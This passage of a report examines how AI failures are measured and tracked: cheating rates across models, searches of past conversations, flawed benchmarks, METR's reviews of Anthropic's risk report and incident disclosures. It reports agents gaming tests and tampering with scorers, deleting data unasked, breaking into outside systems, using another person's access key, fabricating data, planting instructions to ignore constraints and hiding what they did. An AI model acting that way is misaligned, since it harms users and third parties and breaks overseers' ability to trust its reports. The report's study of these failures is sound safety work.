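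| Google's penalty | Google, when it analysed an existing run | A similar run with the reasoning hidden from the grader | Language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run |
| OpenAI's graders | An automatic search of training records | OpenAI found no measurable damage that needed explaining | The search can detect a repeat, but GPT-5.4 Thinking was not retrained for comparison |
| Long-running model | OpenAI, during monitored use by staff | Training the model to remember instructions helped | No serious circumvention in several weeks |

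Users could notice flattery, goblins and unauthorised actions, but not the grading mistakes, because reasoning that leaves out a shortcut looks the same as reasoning from a model that took none. Developers have to look for that kind of fault in the training process, as OpenAI did with its search. A comparison like Google's would also have been useful in the other cases, since a second training run without the thumbs-up reward or the Nerdy reward could have tested directly whether that reward caused the flaw.

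The goblin case also shows why developers should keep testing after removing a faulty reward. Companies often train new models partly on answers from old ones, which can pass on the flaw. Redwood Research warns that OpenAI's later models could inherit less informative reasoning in the same way. This would be harder to filter out of the training examples, because a word filter can find most mentions of goblins, but no filter can search for remarks that an earlier model learned to leave out.

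## Production monitoring, outside tests and incident records

A postmortem usually ends soon after the repair. To find out whether a failure became rarer over the following year, developers can count how often it occurs in records of real use, and outsiders can run the same test on each new model. Few people have done either long enough to show a trend.

### Searching past conversations

An evaluation measures only the failures that someone thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for other failures in past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. The method assumes that people react to an unsatisfactory answer, even if they don't complain or notice what went wrong.

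1. A reasoning model, acting as a judge, looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. The judge considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change. If so, it describes the failure, quotes the evidence and rates the severity.
3. Models group similar failures so that OpenAI can see which ones recur.

In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT didn't ask for clarification and wrote code that deleted whole rows without making a backup. The user discovered the mistake only after running the code and losing the data. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, then admitted hours later that it could not do the work. A test that scores a single answer could easily miss both failures.

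Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec. Searching only those conversations is more efficient, but it misses most violations if such conversations are uncommon. For example, if the mood worsens in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation compared with 1% of the rest, there would be 20 violations among the 1,000 and 90 among the other 9,000. Even a perfect judge that reviewed only the 1,000 would find just 18% of the total.

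The search is also likely to miss failures that don't upset the user. People who enjoy flattery may leave in a better mood, and people who believe a false answer have no reason to be upset. Harm to someone outside the conversation may not affect the user's mood. ChatGPT once polished a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge examined that conversation only because the user's own messages expressed distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

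OpenAI hopes to use the findings to improve the Model Spec and direct safety research, but Sheahan does not describe a specific failure that the company fixed as a result. The closest thing to a follow-up is a comparison of three successive models. Judges found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but had more problems with tone. GPT-5.1 was more honest and correct than GPT-5 and better at following instructions. These differences were statistically significant, but Sheahan gives no failure rates, so their size is unclear. People may also have used the newer models for different tasks, which could affect the comparison.

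When judging conversations from a test set labeled by experts, GPT-5 was better than the older models o3 and o1 at finding real failures while avoiding false alarms. If OpenAI replaced o3 with GPT-5 as the judge, it would probably find more failures even if ChatGPT had not changed. To measure a trend, the company would also need to run the new judge on the old conversations.

### Cheating rates in successive models

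Outside testers can give every model the same tasks, which removes the problem of changing users. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data.

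Cheating in this test includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or oversteps a limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

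| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The clearest comparison between successive models is Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, whose rate was ten percentage points lower. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5's rate is 1.2% to 7.8%. If the uncertainty for Opus 5 is larger by the amount its higher rate would usually imply, the difference is about three standard errors and probably not due to chance. Google's improvement looks even bigger, since all its Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, but some of it may come from comparing models of different sizes, because Flash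 is Google's line of faster, cheaper models.

Neither comparison shows which change reduced the cheating. Anthropic may have penalised cheating more effectively, removed loopholes from its training tasks or changed something unrelated. A more capable model might also cheat less because it can finish more of the tasks honestly, or because it is better at recognising when it is being tested. The test covers only 25 scenarios, however often each model repeats them.

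The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, found no such improvement in three earlier OpenAI models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines tests in which a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden code. Cheating meant breaking the rules or going outside the task, such as by searching the internet for the solution. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI ran each model 475 times. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Even the largest of these differences could easily be due to chance.

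The true rates may be higher, because the model that reviewed the runs could miss some cheating. Asking the tested models was no substitute for this review, because they did not reliably admit what they had done and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI saw no clear relationship between capability and cheating across the five models it tested, and concluded that training methods have a large effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% are not comparable, because the two tests use different tasks and define cheating differently, so the gap does not show that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem.

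To isolate the effect of a fix, researchers have to keep the model the same and change one thing. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) did this by varying the prompt. It tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three conditions: no warning, a short instruction to solve the task legitimately, and a list of forbidden actions with a threat of automatic failure. The strictest prompt cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

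That is strong evidence that instructions help, but the instructions also changed how models cheated. Models shifted from searching for published solutions to probing the testing software for the answer. Four models cheated more when warned, though those increases could be chance. The 1,518 runs work out to one attempt per model, task and prompt, so each model had only 23 attempts under each condition.

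### How a faulty test misleads a repair

All these counts depend on the test being sound. If a test marks a correct answer as wrong, developers may try to fix a model that has not failed. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes how Sanmi Koyejo, Sang Truong and colleagues searched for such mistakes. In one benchmark, the expected answer was "$5", and the scoring program rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". Other questions had wrong labels, ambiguous wording or cultural bias.

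The researchers looked for questions with unusual patterns of results, such as those that an unexpectedly large number of models got wrong. A language model then examined these questions and suggested what might be wrong with them, and people made the final check. Across nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the questions flagged for review had demonstrable flaws. That figure does not measure how many flawed questions the method missed. For example, the method would probably miss a wrong answer key that most models agree with.

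The team estimates that as many as one in 20 items are invalid. At that rate, invalid items can make up most of a good model's recorded failures. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and its scoring program marks every correct answer to 50 of them as wrong. A model that answers 60% of the valid questions correctly fails 380 of them, so the faulty questions make up only 12% of its 430 recorded failures. For a model that answers 98% of the valid questions correctly, they make up 72% of 69 recorded failures, because it fails only 19 valid questions. Training that model on its recorded failures would mostly teach it to match the scoring program's mistakes.

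Faulty questions can also change how models rank. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom in one comparison and rose to second place after the researchers corrected the benchmark. A company that used the uncorrected test to choose between two versions of its own model might release the worse one. The researchers want benchmark developers to keep correcting their tests after publication, but Stanford HAI reports that many developers are reluctant to commit to this.

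A test can also be too easy to cheat on. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information it was not supposed to have. In Kouremetis's study, models without a warning passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the pass rate alone would overstate their skill by more than half. A repair that stopped the cheating could lower the score, and might then be mistaken for one that damaged the model.

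GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that it spoiled a major evaluation. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours when runs with cheating counted as failures, and roughly ten times as long when they counted as successes.

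Sometimes a fault in the test provokes the cheating. AISI accidentally made one hacking task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing system. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The behaviour is a real failure, but a cheating rate that includes impossible tasks may be higher than the rate on tasks that a model can complete honestly.

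### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A failure rate can be low for reasons other than a successful repair. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm.

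METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had probably been low in July, though this was only their best guess. They based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

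This distinction matters for future models. Training that removed a dangerous tendency from one model might also work on its successor. But if a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious damage, a more capable successor with the same tendency could be dangerous.

The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes, which did not alter the conclusions. The company does not appear to have published a reply. It had already acknowledged in its report that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed.

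METR had much more access for its second review, which covered the section on AI systems that speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Limited capabilities may therefore soon stop being a good reason for confidence.

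Monitoring can miss incidents, as Anthropic found after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests of hacking skill. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 records of model runs and found three incidents, but overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting records for METR, and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

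Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million records that remained. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of the search, because a method that finds only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so other kinds of incidents might be harder to find.

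Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two tendencies in the models: reasoning their way to a convenient conclusion, and taking harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, but had not managed to remove them.

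### What developers disclose

Outsiders usually learn about such incidents only if the developer tells them. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The researchers had reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

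It published them on 16 September, along with six new incident reports. Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*, describes a framework for how OpenAI will track, investigate and disclose misalignment. All six incidents involved unreleased research models or training runs. They included these:

- A model inserted unauthorised instructions into the summaries it wrote to continue long tasks. Some told it to disregard its constraints. OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries.
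- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data without saying so.
- A model looking for a company's earnings figures found and used someone else's exposed access key. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up.
- Models uploaded data to temporary file-hosting sites so that they could cite it as a source.

Other developers can use these descriptions to look for the same behaviour in their own models. The last one also suggests a cause, since a reward for citing sources could encourage a model to create a source. But Constantin's accounts of the four incidents don't include a confirmed cause, a repair or a retest, so they can't show that the behaviour stopped. Only the first account gives a count, 27, which is hard to interpret without the total number of summaries that OpenAI checked.

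Readers could judge a repair if the disclosure gave the failure rate before and after it on a held-out test. When OpenAI published the framework, it said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep developing at full speed for much longer.

### Why incident databases do not give failure rates

Public databases collect reports of failures in many developers' AI systems, including failures that a company might prefer not to mention. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving. The reports come from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, and a language model sorted them into categories. In 43.4% of the reports, the agent did more than the user wanted, and in 17.2% it did something destructive, such as deleting files. Most incidents caused little or no lasting harm, but the model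 rated 3.4% as severe.

The creators describe these as reports, not verified events. Even if every report were accurate, the total would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents did or how many failures went unreported. Suppose agents do a million tasks in one year and fail at 1 in 1,000, and users post 1% of the failures, which produces 10 reports. If agents do five million tasks the next year and fail half as often, and users post the same share of failures, the number of reports will rise to 25.

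The share of each type of failure in the database is also a poor guide to how common it is. The database has nearly three times as many destructive actions as cases of reward hacking, but a user whose files have vanished will notice and may complain publicly, while one whose agent faked a test result may never find out.

Testers' collections have a similar limitation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws 18 of its cases from METR's own evaluations but doesn't include every cheating attempt found there. Because METR selected the cases, their number can't show whether agents are improving. The list can still show how far agents have gone. In 25 incidents, an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs,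 so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

Databases could still help developers find causes if the reports contained enough detail. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that most databases lack this detail because they rely on voluntary reports and public information. In their example, a customer-service agent looks up people's past orders, but the order system limits how often it can make requests. When a lookup fails, the agent gives generic advice. A customer could report only the bad advice, and a developer reading that report might retrain the model, which would not fix the problem. The agent's activity log would show that the lookup had failed.

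Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep these logs, along with records of the system's design and the tools the agent used, and give them to investigators on request. The logs may contain private conversations or trade secrets, so companies could not publish all of them. Aviation and healthcare already have formal systems for collecting detailed accounts of accidents and near misses, which investigators use to find causes that no single report would reveal.
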